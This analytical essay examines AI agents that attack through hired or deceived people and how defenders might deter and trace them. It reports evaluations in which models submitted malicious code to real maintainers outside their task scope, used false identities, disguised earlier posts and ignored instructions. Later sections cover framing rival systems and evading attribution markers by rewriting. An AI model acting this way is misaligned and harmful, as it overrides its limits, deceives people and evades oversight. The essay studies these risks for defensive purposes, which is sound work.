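*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how researchers at AISI tested this. They took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation. With 16 such additions, it attacked in every sample, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25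 samples.

So a simple misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They can't be certain, because they rely partly on what the model writes about its own reasoning, and the model may have noticed that the follow-up was a simulation.

Other models sometimes do the same thing. The researchers gave eight models 100 invented cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party, usually by way of a software maintainer. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rates were 8% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1% or less for the other four. Anthropic's newer models made far fewer attempts than Mythos 5, but they were more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being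 tested, so their lower rates may not carry over to real use.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same evaluation, in which GPT-6 Astra had already shown this behaviour. The model created false identities to deceive software developers, and sometimes offered a project harmless contributions before the malicious one. In the ten scenarios that most often provoked such behaviour, it attacked outside targets in 26 of 50 samples. After the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49.

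That is a large effect for one sentence, and it suggests clear instructions are worth giving even though they don't stop every attack. The absolute rates deserve more caution. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and Souly and colleagues think GPT-6 Astra may have behaved worse because it recognised that it was in a simulation.

### Why these systems went through people

In all these cases, the person could do something that the AI system could not easily do. The TaskRabbit worker could solve a CAPTCHA, people on RentAHuman can do physical tasks and have verified accounts, and the maintainer could accept code. There is no evidence that an AI system picked a human because humans were safe from retaliation.

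AI agents often reach machines directly when they can. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reviews incidents disclosed between May and September 2026, and in most of them agents did this. In the largest, about 700 agents built on an OpenAI research model took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and compromised some of its systems. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that their record contains only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed. People who help an attack without knowing it have nothing to report, so attacks through people could be more common than the record suggests.

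The models didn't mention retaliation when they gave reasons for holding back, either. Järviniemi and colleagues found two main kinds of reasons. Some models said that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while others, including Mythos 5, mostly cited practical obstacles such as being unable to open an account. The agent in the original incident came closest to showing concern about consequences when it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. This would help it avoid a penalty, but it would also help it get the code approved.

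None of this is strong evidence that the non-retaliation rule is safe. No target in these cases was an AI system known to punish other AI systems but never humans, so no attacker had such a rule to exploit. A simulation like AISI's could test fairly directly whether attackers would exploit such a rule. Researchers would give an agent two routes to the same target, one direct and one through a person, and vary only what the agent knew about whom the defender punishes. If agents chose the route through the person more often when they knew the defender spared humans, the rule would be attracting attacks through people.

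## Why protecting people from retaliation could invite attacks through them

Since no attacker has yet had a non-retaliation rule to exploit, the claim that the rule would invite attacks through people rests on argument and on comparisons with human crime. The argument has five premises:

1. The defender will not penalise people.
2. The sender can get people to act for it.
3. The defender finds it harder to identify or reach the sender when a person stands between them.
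4. Going through a person costs the sender less than the penalty it avoids.
5. Nothing else deters the people whom the sender would use.

If all five are true, a sender that is deterred from attacking directly can attack through a person instead. Each can be disputed, and the last is the weakest.

### Where the argument is weak

A defender that keeps the rule will not penalise people, but this sacrifices deterrence only over those who know or suspect enough to be afraid. A technician who believes that the device is a temperature sensor would ignore a threat against saboteurs, because it wouldn't seem to apply to them. The defender can also still disable the device, so not punishing the technician doesn't make the attack succeed.

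Recruiting people used to be slow. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that security planners usually assume an attacker has to find helpers through dark-web forums, encrypted messages or personal contacts, which limits how many attacks it can organise. They compare newer sites like RentAHuman, which let software buy physical action, to CAPTCHA-solving services, which let it buy human perception. An AI agent that hires people gains the use of their physical abilities, which Krook says include driving cars, moving objects and dealing with other people face to face.

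But posting a job is much easier than getting it done. Nearly all the places in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample were still unfilled, and a serious attacker needs someone like a technician with a pass to the pump room, who is much rarer than a person with a camera. Although the attacker needs only one person to agree, anyone who refuses might call the police, so each refusal gives the defender another chance of a warning.

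It is not clear that attacking through a person hides the sender. The defender may see only a pass and a face on a camera, which don't reveal who wrote the instructions. But the technician has a bank record, a message history and a memory of what happened, whereas a purely digital attack leaves no witness to question. Using a person also doesn't always make the sender harder to reach. A hostile system that keeps copies of itself on servers abroad is equally hard to shut down whether it attacks through a person or directly.

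Losing its servers and accounts would probably cost a hostile system far more than the $2,000 it pays the technician. But the system would have to spend more than that fee, because some people will take the money and do nothing, and others will bungle the job or demand more. Some AI systems may also have little to lose from a penalty. For example, a system that can replace a blocked account in minutes has no reason to pay a human to protect it from blocking.

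The most serious objection is that police and courts, which the rule doesn't bind, can still punish someone who knowingly acts as a proxy. A technician who knows what the device does risks prison with or without the rule, and the defender's report makes a conviction more likely. This objection fails for people whom the law can't or won't punish, including workers in countries that don't cooperate with the investigation and most people who had no idea what they were doing.

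Swedish gangs have exploited a gap of this kind. According to DW, police say that criminal networks increasingly recruit children to carry out shootings and deliver weapons because the law did not allow anyone under 15 to be prosecuted. Courthouse News reports that older criminals also use children to avoid getting caught themselves. A hostile AI that attacks through people would want both advantages too. Since the gangs got both at once, we can't tell from their behaviour how much the children's immunity alone would have attracted them.

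### A model of the sender's choice

A simple model can separate the two advantages. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. The sender compares two payoffs:

direct attack: g − pL

attack through a person: g − h − qL

Here g is the sender's expected gain, allowing for the chance of failure, and L is the penalty it suffers if the defender traces the attack to it. The defender traces a direct attack with probability p and an attack through a person with probability q. Hiring the person costs h. The sender gets zero if it does nothing.

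Let g be 10, L be 20, p be 0.8, h be 1 and q be 0.2. A direct attack is then worth 10 − 16 = −6, so the sender won't try it. An attack through a person is worth 10 − 1 − 4 = 5. The table shows what happens if one number changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Direct attack | Through a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 5 |
| q rises to 0.45 | −6 | 0 |
| L rises to 45 | −26 | 0 |
| h rises to 6 | −6 | 0 |
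| q rises to 0.8 | −6 | −7 |

At zero the sender gains nothing by attacking, and any further change in the same direction deters it.

In the last row, the defender traces the sender equally well on both routes, and the sender gives up even though the person is as immune as before. So the attack here depends on concealment, and immunity alone is not enough to motivate it. The sender prefers to go through a person when (p − q)L is greater than h, and immunity affects that condition only through the price of hiring.

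The same condition shows a danger in punishing AI systems more severely. With the other starting values unchanged, the sender attacks directly if L is below about 1.7, attacks through a person if L is between 1.7 and 45, and does not attack only if L is above 45. Over most of that range, a heavier penalty for AI systems makes attacking through people more attractive without stopping the attack. A developer who gave a defender much stronger powers against other AI systems, but no better means of tracing them, could leave technicians and account holders more exposed.

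In the model, both routes offer the same gain, but often they don't. A direct attack on the offline pump-room network would gain the sender nothing, so the sender would need to go through a person regardless of the defender's policy on retaliation. The known cases look similar.

### Letting the defender penalise people

Now suppose that the defender drops the rule and imposes a penalty s on the person with probability r. The sender doesn't suffer this penalty, but it may have to pay more to hire someone who fears it. Let k be the share of the expected penalty that the person foresees and charges for. The cost of hiring rises by k × r × s, and the sender's payoff falls from 5 to

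5 − k·r·s.

If r is 0.5 and the person charges for the whole risk, so that k is 1, a penalty of 10 brings the payoff to zero. If the person charges for only a fifth of the risk, the penalty has to be 50. With the technician's $2,000 fee as one unit, these penalties are $20,000 and $100,000. If the person knows nothing about the attack, k is zero and no penalty can bring the payoff to zero.

Heavy penalties on people who knowingly act as proxies can deter attacks. A defender that rules out such penalties gives up a means of protection, and anyone arguing for the rule has to admit this. Whether the penalties would be fair is a separate question, discussed later.

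How much the defender gives up depends on the penalties courts already impose. Suppose a court would impose a penalty of 8 with the same probability of 0.5, and the technician charges the sender for the full expected penalty. The fee rises by 4 and the sender's payoff falls to 1, so the defender would need a penalty of only 2 to bring it to zero. If the court penalty were 10, the defender would not need to add one.

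Penalties can also make tracing harder. A technician who fears the defender may delete messages that would have led to the sender. If this cut q from 0.2 to 0.1, the sender would gain 2. If the people it used charged for only a fifth of their risk, the defender would have to raise its penalty by 20 to cancel that gain. Prosecutors can offset this problem by offering leniency in return for evidence, and a defender that could punish people might do the same. But it would then be using the threat of harm to get cooperation, which requires a good deal of trust in its judgment.

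#### Employers and employees

Economists have studied the same mechanism in ordinary firms. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, asked whether the state should punish employees for accidents when their employer already has to pay for the harm. In their example, an accident costs $500,000. The chance of an accident is 4% if the employee is careless and 1% if the employee takes care, which requires effort equivalent to $2,000. After an accident, the firm can withhold at most about $32,000 in wages, which isn't enough to make care worthwhile for the employee.

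Then the state adds a fine of $100,000. The employee now takes care, but still has a 1% risk of paying the fine, and wants $1,000 in extra expected pay to accept that risk. The employer therefore bears the expected cost of the employee's fine through wages, so k is 1.

The firm in the example is willing to pay because careful employees cause fewer accidents, which lowers its total expected cost per employee from $50,000 to $38,000. A sender would get no such benefit, since it wants the damage. A penalty on the technician would only add to the sender's expenses.

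Polinsky and Shavell find that fining employees helps only if the firm can't discipline them enough. Where it can, making the firm pay for the harm is sufficient. That fits the last row of the table, in which a sender that reliably suffers the penalty gives up even though the person isn't penalised. But their firm always pays after an accident, while a sender with q at 0.2 escapes the penalty four times out of five. On this point, the case for penalising people is stronger for proxies than for employees, because the person may be the only party who can be penalised.

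Other parts of Polinsky and Shavell's analysis favour caution. The risk of mistaken verdicts weakens the case for punishing employees, who may take excessive care or avoid useful work to escape punishment. Honest technicians might likewise refuse to install unfamiliar equipment, or charge the water company more for doing it. Polinsky and Shavell would also punish an employee only for falling below a standard of care, but would make the firm pay whether or not the employee met it. The closest equivalent here is to penalise only people who knew about the attack or should have known. The defender would then have to judge what the technician knew, which it can rarely do.

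A sender could also promise to cover any penalty. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, such a promise from a firm can be harmless because the firm still ends up paying. A sender that kept its promise would likewise bear the whole expected penalty. But an anonymous AI system has little reason to pay once the job is done, and it loses nothing by making a false promise. If the technician believes the promise, k falls.

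### Do people charge for the risk?

The best evidence on k comes from drug couriers at the Mexican border. For *The Market for Mules* (2014), Bjerk and Mason collected court documents on arrests at California's border crossings from mid-2006 to 2010. About half recorded the pay couriers said they had received or expected, and the median was $1,313.

Among 243 couriers caught with cocaine, reported pay was about $1,200 higher for each extra year of expected prison time if caught. Among 203 caught with methamphetamine, it was about $1,400 higher. For marijuana couriers, who usually faced less than two years, pay had no clear link to sentence length. They did earn roughly $420 more for an extra 50 kilograms, perhaps because officers and their dogs find large loads more easily. If so, the extra pay was for a higher risk of being caught (r) rather than a longer sentence (s).

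Bjerk and Mason can't fully rule out that couriers simply get a share of the load's value. They think it unlikely, because pay for cocaine and methamphetamine stops rising at about the load size where sentences stop rising, even though larger loads are worth more. The figures also come only from couriers who got caught and talked, and nobody could check what they said. Even so, the study is fairly good evidence that some people charge for the risk of punishment.

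The share of the risk that couriers charge for is harder to estimate. Bjerk and Mason put the chance of getting caught at roughly 7.5%, so charging $1,200 for an extra year in prison if caught is equivalent to charging about $16,000 for a year in prison that is certain. Average annual income was about $13,400 on the Mexican side of the border and $32,200 on the American side, in 2010 dollars. If a year in prison cost a courier one year's income, k would be slightly above 1 by the Mexican figure and about a half by the American one. Most people would presumably pay more than their lost income to stay out of prison, which would make k lower.

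Even full pass-through does not guarantee deterrence. The loads were often worth tens of thousands of dollars, so a smuggler could easily afford $1,200 for another year of risk. A penalty that stops a sender with a gain of 10 would do little to deter one with a gain of 100.

Other evidence suggests that people underestimate the risk. Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman proposed in 1986 that drug enforcement raises prices like a tax, because dealers demand more money for taking more risk. Yet Caulkins and MacCoun (2003) report in *Limited Rationality and the Limits of Supply Reduction* that the retail prices of cocaine and heroin in the United States fell by 70–80% as enforcement became tougher. The number of people incarcerated for drug offences grew from 42,000 in 1980 to 470,000 in 2000. Caulkins and MacCoun suggest that dealers' poor judgment about risk may partly explain why prices fell.

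This is weak evidence about k, because much else changed over those years. Caulkins and MacCoun note that suppliers may have become more efficient, or that prices in 1980 may have been unusually high, and they have no way to measure how far dealers misjudged the risk. Bjerk and Mason's evidence is more informative because it compares couriers at the same crossings.

Caulkins and MacCoun point out that a legal business that loses money eventually closes, but a drug business can go on indefinitely if its workers accept too little pay for the danger, because nothing corrects their mistake. A cartel that needs thousands of couriers has to pay enough to attract fairly cautious ones, but a sender that needs one technician can ask around and hire whoever worries least, so the relevant k may be well below the average.

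#### Ending children's immunity

Sweden has now narrowed the legal gap that its gangs exploited. Parliament cut the age of criminal responsibility to 14, as Euronews' *Swedish parliament cuts age of criminal responsibility to 14* (2026) reports; the government had first proposed 13. The lower age applies to especially serious crimes such as murder and aggravated weapons offences, and the vote was 281 to 66, according to the Norwegian news item *SVT* (NRK, 2026). It is too early to know whether the change will work.

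Denmark tried something similar when it lowered the age of criminal responsibility from 15 to 14 for 20 months. Damm, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Lowering the Minimum Age of Criminal Responsibility*, used national records on 162,959 people to compare monthly crime rates among 14-year-olds before, during and after the reform. They found no evidence that the reform reduced crime. Reported crimes by 14-year-olds rose while it was in force, especially among those who had offended before.

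So removing immunity doesn't necessarily deter the people who had it. But the Danish study covers youth crime in general, and most of those offences probably involved no recruiter, so it can't show whether gangs had to pay 14-year-olds more after they lost immunity. Crime also didn't change among 13-year-olds, who remained immune. It might have risen if gangs had moved on to younger children, though a small rise would be hard to detect among all the other offences.

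#### Switching to people who don't know

A sender can also respond to penalties by telling its proxies less. Smugglers on the same border sometimes hide drugs in the cars of people who don't know the drugs are there. Victor Clark Alfaro, an organised crime expert interviewed by inewsource (2023), says that the cartels don't have to pay these "blind mules" and that the mules know nothing about the cartels to reveal under questioning. In the model's terms, h is close to zero, k is zero, and q may be lower too.

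Blind mules have drawbacks, since a driver who doesn't know about the drugs can't help protect or deliver them. Suppose the sender pays an unwitting technician the same fee of 1 and loses another 3 to failed attempts, which leaves the attack worth 2. Without penalties, an attack through a knowing technician is worth 5, so the sender prefers that. With r at 0.5 and k at 1, a penalty above 6 lowers that value to less than 2, and the sender switches to deceiving someone.

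The penalty of 10 that seemed to deter the attack would then only change who carries it out. Raising the penalty to 50 would not deter an unwitting technician, but raising q from 0.2 to 0.3 would reduce the sender's payoff from deceiving the technician to zero.

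## Tracing an attack to the AI behind the person

Research on attribution is relevant to how much a defender can improve its tracing, and most of it is about states that attack each other's computer networks.

### How investigators decide who did it

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe attribution as a judgement that becomes more or less certain as evidence comes in. They reject the common view that it is a technical problem that investigators either solve or don't. They divide the evidence into three levels: technical evidence shows how the attack worked, operational evidence shows how the attacker organised it and what sort of attacker it was, and strategic evidence concerns who was responsible and why.

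In the pump-room case, the technical work is taking the device apart and checking whose pass opened the door. The operational work is finding out how someone recruited and paid the technician, and whether other water companies have found the same device. The strategic question is which AI system directed the job and what it had to gain.

Answers tend to get less certain from one level to the next. Investigators can examine the device directly, but they can only form hypotheses about a motive and test them. Rid and Buchanan warn that a lot of technical detail doesn't necessarily make the strategic answer more certain. A wider range of sources helps more. When American investigators discovered in 1998 that someone was copying data from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities, they started with digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspect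 buildings. Together these pointed to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

Some familiar clues work only on human attackers. According to an American indictment of five Chinese army officers, their servers followed office hours in Shanghai and went quiet at lunchtime. An AI system can operate at any hour, and it can write in most languages without the mistakes that investigators look for. Other clues may still work. Human attackers reuse servers and software because it is efficient, and an AI system has the same reason to do so.

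Rid and Buchanan note that the damage from an attack often determines how much the victim spends on finding the culprit. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued more broadly in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that anonymous attacks on low-value targets are common because tracing them is rarely worth the cost. He argued that attacks on high-value targets are easier to attribute, since the victim will pay for a thorough investigation and an ambitious operation gives the attacker more chances to make mistakes. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, similarly observes that investigators have attributed much of the significant activity, contrary to the usual impression.

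This is partly reassuring for the water company, because an attack that cut off a city's water would get a very large investigation. But a sender could avoid one by paying for many small acts of sabotage, each too minor to justify much investigation. Lindsay's argument may also be weaker if AI systems can run complicated operations with fewer mistakes than people make.

### What a hired person adds to the trail, and what they hide

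A hired person leaves payment records and messages, and can also tell investigators when the client first wrote and what the client said the device was for.

Rid and Buchanan think a link to an individual can make attribution much stronger. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced the online handle "cpyy" to a person named Chen Ping. Chen's photo albums showed military hats and an office building in Shanghai, which the researcher identified as the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Staff at two other security companies, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical about the value of such research.

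The comparison with the technician is imperfect because Chen apparently worked for the organisation behind the attack, whereas the technician works for the victim. Investigators who identify the technician therefore learn nothing about the sender unless they can trace the money or the messages further.

Using a person can also hide the sender. A sender that pays somebody with a valid pass doesn't have to break in, so investigators may have no malicious email or stolen password to analyse. The person could also plausibly have acted alone. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, recall that many people at first blamed Russia when a flood of traffic overwhelmed Estonia's internet in 2007. Russia denied it, and Estonia eventually fined one of its own citizens, an ethnic Russian. Finding that person didn't settle whether anybody else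 was behind the attack. States can exploit this uncertainty, and *Honing Cyber Attribution* treats their use of non-state agents as a particular obstacle to holding them responsible.

Investigators may also see what they expect. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials who trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran gave the orders. A defender trained to look for hostile AI systems might similarly assume that an AI directed a technician who acted only out of hatred for the company.

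The involvement of a person probably makes an attack easier to trace to the AI behind it if that person cooperates and the payment records survive. Otherwise, investigators may find the person who carried out the attack but have no way to trace the AI.

### Several suspects and one defender

The cases so far have had only one possible sender. When there are several, the defender has to decide which of them to penalise, and the suspects know this. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) analyses this situation with a two-stage game.

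1. Chance gives at most one of the suspects an opportunity to attack. That suspect knows how much it would gain and decides whether to attack.
2. The defender receives a signal, which may be misleading. It then decides whom to penalise, if anyone.

The defender's signal can be wrong in three ways. It can indicate an attack when there was none (a false alarm), miss a real attack (a detection failure), or point to the wrong suspect (a misidentification). The defender gains by penalising the guilty party and loses by penalising an innocent one, so it penalises a suspect only when it is confident enough. Its confidence depends on the signal and on how often it expects each suspect to attack.

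The main result follows from that last point. If one suspect becomes more aggressive, the others do too. The defender attributes more of the ambiguous attacks to the aggressive suspect and fewer to everyone else, so the others face less risk of a penalty and attack more often. As Baliga puts it in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, once Americans expect attacks from Russia, "anybody can hack us and we would think it's likely Russia".

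If every suspect doubled its attack rate, none would look less suspicious than before. The effect therefore leads to only one possible level of violence, unlike some models of crime waves, which allow several. The game has a single equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player wants to depart.

#### An example with two AI systems

This example adapts one by Baliga and colleagues, replacing their two countries with AI systems X and Y and multiplying their numbers by 100. X and Y are equally likely to get a chance to attack through a technician. Either system would lose 100 if penalized. X would gain 100 from an attack in 80% of cases and 50 in the rest. Y would gain 100 in half of cases and 25 in the rest.

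Two-thirds of X's attacks leave a payment clue, because the technician's money came through an exchange that both systems use. The defender misses the other third. A third of Y's attacks leave the payment clue, a third leave a wording clue typical of Y, and the defender misses the rest. The defender gains 25 from penalising a guilty system and loses 75 from penalising an innocent one, so it needs to be more than 75% sure that a system is guilty before penalising it.

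Suppose each system attacks only when it would gain 100. A payment clue then points to X with a probability of

(0.8 × 2/3) ÷ (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3) ≈ 76%.

That is just enough to penalise X. A wording clue proves that Y attacked. X therefore expects to lose 67 by attacking, which deters it if it would gain only 50. Y expects to lose 33, which deters it if it would gain only 25.

If Y's smaller gain rises from 25 to 50, Y attacks at every opportunity, and a payment clue now points to X with only 62% probability. The defender stops penalising X, so X attacks at every opportunity too, although nothing about X has changed.

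| Situation | X attacks | Y attacks | After a payment clue | After a wording clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% of opportunities | 50% | Penalise X (76% likely) | Penalise Y (certain) |
| Y has more to gain | 100% | 100% | No penalty (X 67% likely) | Penalise Y (certain) |
| Defender finds the missed attacks by X, but they look like Y's | 100% | 100% | No penalty (X 67% likely) | No penalty (50% each) |

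The last row returns to the original gains and shows a case where detecting more attacks leads to less deterrence. The defender now detects the one-third of X's attacks that it used to miss, but these all contain wording that resembles Y's. It can no longer be sure about Y after a wording clue, so it stops penalising Y, and Y attacks more. That makes payment clues less reliable evidence against X, and deterrence of X fails too.

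A human acting alone could have the same effect as Y. If sabotage by angry employees becomes more common, each new incident is less likely to be the work of an AI system, and hostile AI systems can attack with less risk. The non-retaliation rule prevents the defender from using penalties to deter those employees.

### Which improvements help

In their model, Baliga and colleagues find four kinds of improvement that never weaken deterrence and two that can. The right-hand column applies them to the water company.

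| Change | Effect on deterrence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detect more attacks that the defender can attribute correctly | Never harmful | Find payments from a wallet that only X controls |
| Miss attacks that it would otherwise attribute to the wrong suspect | Never harmful | Overlook attacks by X that resemble Y's |
| Reduce false alarms | Never harmful | Keep a register of approved devices |
| Detect more attacks without changing how well it identifies attackers | Never harmful | Inspect every socket more often |
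| Detect more attacks that are especially hard to attribute | Can backfire | Find the attacks by X that resemble Y's |
| Refine a clue that is already strong enough to trigger a penalty | Can backfire | Look for a rare signature in X's messages |

An honest technician might cause a false alarm by installing a new sensor without telling anybody. If such cases are rare, an unknown device is stronger evidence of an attack, and the defender is more willing to respond.

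The last row is surprising because the defender has strictly better evidence. Baliga and colleagues imagine that the United States retaliates after some attacks from North Korean servers, even though these could be false alarms. The United States then learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When the code is missing, the Americans have more reason than before to suspect a false alarm. In the numerical example, the chance that they retaliate when the servers are the only evidence falls from two-thirds to one-third, and North Korea's attack rate rises from 25% to 33%.

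These results hold if the suspects know how good the defender's evidence is. An improvement they don't know about can't embolden them, so it can only help. The model also gives the defender no way to stop an attack after detecting it. In practice, a water company that finds a device can unplug it, which reduces the sender's gain, so the company should almost never prefer to miss one. But money spent on detection may still do little for deterrence unless the defender can also tell the suspects apart.

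### Deciding on the penalties in advance

A defender that decides after each attack whether a penalty is worthwhile will sometimes be too lenient, because it is too late to deter that attack. Baliga and colleagues show that if the defender can commit to a policy in advance, every suspect attacks less, or at least no more. A military might do this by publishing a doctrine, with consequences for commanders who ignore it. A developer could build the policy into the defender.

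The best policy is harsher only in some cases. In one example, the defender has a single suspect and may see either a weak clue or a strong one. If the defender can't commit to a policy in advance, it retaliates half the time after either clue, and the suspect attacks whenever it can. If it can commit, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after the strong clue and never after the weak one. This deters the suspect whenever its gain from attacking is low, which is half the time.

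On the same numbers, however, the share of penalties that hit an innocent suspect rises from three in eight to one in two, because attacks have become rarer while false alarms have not. The total number of mistaken penalties still falls. A developer might accept this if the penalty is suspending an AI system's account for a day. It would be much harder to accept if the penalties fell on people, and the non-retaliation rule avoids that problem by exempting them.

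Baliga and colleagues also advise the defender to commit to being tougher on the adversaries it can most easily deter, rather than concentrating on the most aggressive one. An adversary may be easier to deter because its attacks are easy to attribute or because it responds strongly to a slightly higher risk of retaliation. They criticise a proposal to hold governments responsible for every attack that comes from their territory, since location is weak evidence. By the same reasoning, the defender shouldn't penalise an AI system just because the technician's instructions came through its account.

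### Framing a rival

A third AI system, Z, could frame X. It might introduce itself to the technician as X, copy X's style and send the money through X's usual exchange. When investigators question the technician, they would then get an honest but mistaken account that X was behind the attack.

States already disguise the source of their attacks. Baliga and colleagues cite American officials who say Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. Russian hackers have also used Iranian tools.

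Baliga and colleagues extend their model by letting one attacker, Z, imitate the others. Other things being equal, Z is more likely to imitate a suspect that is aggressive, easy to detect, easy to identify or easy to copy. Being easy to identify makes a suspect, X, a better cover because if X's attacks nearly always leave the same clue, a defender that finds the clue will strongly suspect X and suspect Z less. When X really does attack, it can also benefit from the confusion by claiming that somebody framed it.

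The model probably understates the temptation to frame another AI system. Its attackers gain nothing when another attacker is harmed, so the imitator only wants to escape a penalty. But Z may also want the defender to damage X, and could turn the defender's power to punish AI systems against X by acting through one technician. The non-retaliation rule makes an AI system a more attractive scapegoat than a human, because the defender won't penalise a human whom Z frames.

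A defender can partly protect itself by asking who controlled each piece of evidence. Z chose the name, style and story that the technician saw, so these should count for little. Exchange or AI company records that Z couldn't alter should count for more. Several clues that agree are reassuring only if Z couldn't have planted them all.

### When blaming is worthwhile

Even a correct attribution may not be worth acting on. Edwards and colleagues point out that Syria didn't immediately blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility, although victims in such cases can often tell who was responsible. A public accusation with nothing to back it up can make the victim look weak.

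Their "blame game" has one attacker and one victim. The attacker may or may not be vulnerable, which means that blame would hurt it. The victim may or may not know which. A victim that doesn't know should blame the attacker if its estimate v of the chance that the attacker is vulnerable satisfies

v > (C − n) / (g + C).

Here g is what the victim gains by blaming a vulnerable attacker, C is what it loses by blaming an invulnerable one, and n is what it loses by doing nothing. For example, if g is 40, C is 60 and n is 10, the victim should blame the attacker if v is above 50%. If public anger raises n to 40, the threshold falls to 20%. A defender whose owners demand a visible response would therefore act on much weaker grounds, although the evidence hasn't changed.

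An invulnerable attacker always attacks in this model, however good the victim's evidence. A sender that can replace a blocked account in minutes fits this description. Tracing it may help the defender block the current attack but won't discourage the next one. Edwards and colleagues conclude that victims rarely benefit from better attribution and should instead reduce the attacker's gain or increase its loss.

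That conclusion seems too strong. The results behind it show that a vulnerable attacker, one that would lose more from being blamed than it gains from attacking, may still attack if it expects the victim to be too uncertain to respond. If the victim becomes confident enough to blame it, and the attacker knows this, the attacker gives up. The finding is more persuasive for attackers that would lose nothing by being blamed.

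### From an agent to its owner's account

Investigators often can't tell which AI company's model an agent runs on, let alone whose account pays for it. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, the company detected the intrusion while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its own evaluation. Nobody knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible until the two investigations connected. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, use this case to show the gap they want to close, which is that the victim sees only what the agent does and the vendor (the company hosting the model) sees only which account is using it.

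One proposed method is to put a marker, called a canary, in something the agent will read. An authorised body such as the police then asks the AI vendor to search its logs for that marker within a short period. If the agent's owner isn't trying to hide, an unusual reference code is enough, because the vendor can look for the exact text.

A hostile owner could have software reword every message before the model sees it. To handle this, Chocron and colleagues use several markers based on meaning or style, such as the writer's mood or the way they hold a conversation. Each marker is common, but a particular combination within a few minutes is rare. The authority picks some markers at random from a longer list and keeps the selection secret from the owner. The vendor reports a match if a session contains enough of the selected markers.

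Searching a vendor's logs for marked text could suit an attack through a person particularly well. A technician who cooperates with the police could let them write the next few messages to the client and include markers to search for. If the contact has ended, an exact search for something the technician wrote earlier might still work, provided the vendor has kept its logs.

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on conversations, web pages and hacking exercises. The results below are for five markers. The vendor had to find three of them in a conversation and four in the other two settings. "Targeted rewriting" means the owner knows the full list of possible markers and alters any that appear.

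| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96% | 83% | 19% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 97% | 96% | 94% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96% | 93% | 71% | 3.6% |

The method is weakest against targeted rewriting in conversations, the setting closest to the technician's. With nine markers, the vendor still found 85% after such rewriting. The rewriting also removed over a quarter of the names and numbers from the messages, which would be a problem for a sender trying to arrange a visit to a particular pump room. An owner who knew the rules could instead discard every conversation with suspiciously many possible markers, but in one test this discarded 84% of ordinary conversations.

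Even a low error rate produces many false matches when the vendor searches many conversations. If 10,000 are active at the time, an error rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 innocent matches alongside the right one. A stricter test, which required six of nine markers, cut the error rate to 0.2%, or about 20 innocent matches, but it found only 79% of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore present the output as a list of candidates for someone to review. A defender that penalised every account on the list would mostly penalise the wrong ones.

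The evidence is also fairly artificial, because a language model generated all the conversations. The error rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions. In two of the settings, the marked material was longer than the unmarked material, which may have made it easier to recognise.

Even a perfect match would identify only an account, which someone could have stolen or rented from a student. It wouldn't show whether the account's owner ordered the attack or the agent exceeded its instructions. The method also depends on an honest vendor and can't trace an AI system that runs on its owner's machines. The most dangerous senders have good reason to use their own machines, so the method is likely to work best on careless owners and on criminals who want the convenience of a commercial model.

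### When the person doesn't exist

When the human may be fabricated, as the supportive "reviewer" in the AISI incident was, the first question of attribution is whether there is a person for the rule to protect. Chocron and colleagues describe similar uses of agents, including running many apparently unrelated accounts and conducting romance scams under an invented identity.

Doubt about whether a person was involved arises mostly online. Somebody physically plugged in the pump-room device, so at least one person was there, but an AI system could be running an account that reviews code or requests a password reset. Investigators can check whether several accounts share a payment method, appeared on the same day or always support each other, but this is sometimes true of real colleagues' accounts too. An identity document doesn't prove that a person is operating the account, because a real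 person may have verified it and then rented it out to an AI system.

The marker method could provide some evidence. If a vendor finds a message's markers in one of its sessions, a model has probably read that message. But the recipient might be a person who used a chatbot to translate it or draft a reply. A failed search also proves little, since the model may be running on private machines.

Even a good test would make frequent errors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 accounts are fabricated, and that a test catches 95% of the fabricated accounts but wrongly flags 2% of the real people. It would flag about 48 fabricated accounts and 19 real people, so more than a quarter of the flagged accounts would belong to real people. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever fabricated accounts are a small minority.

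The defender usually doesn't need to know whether the person is real before it acts, since it can refuse the request, ask for confirmation by another route or block the account either way. Penalising the profile would add very little, because the sender would lose only an identity it can replace.

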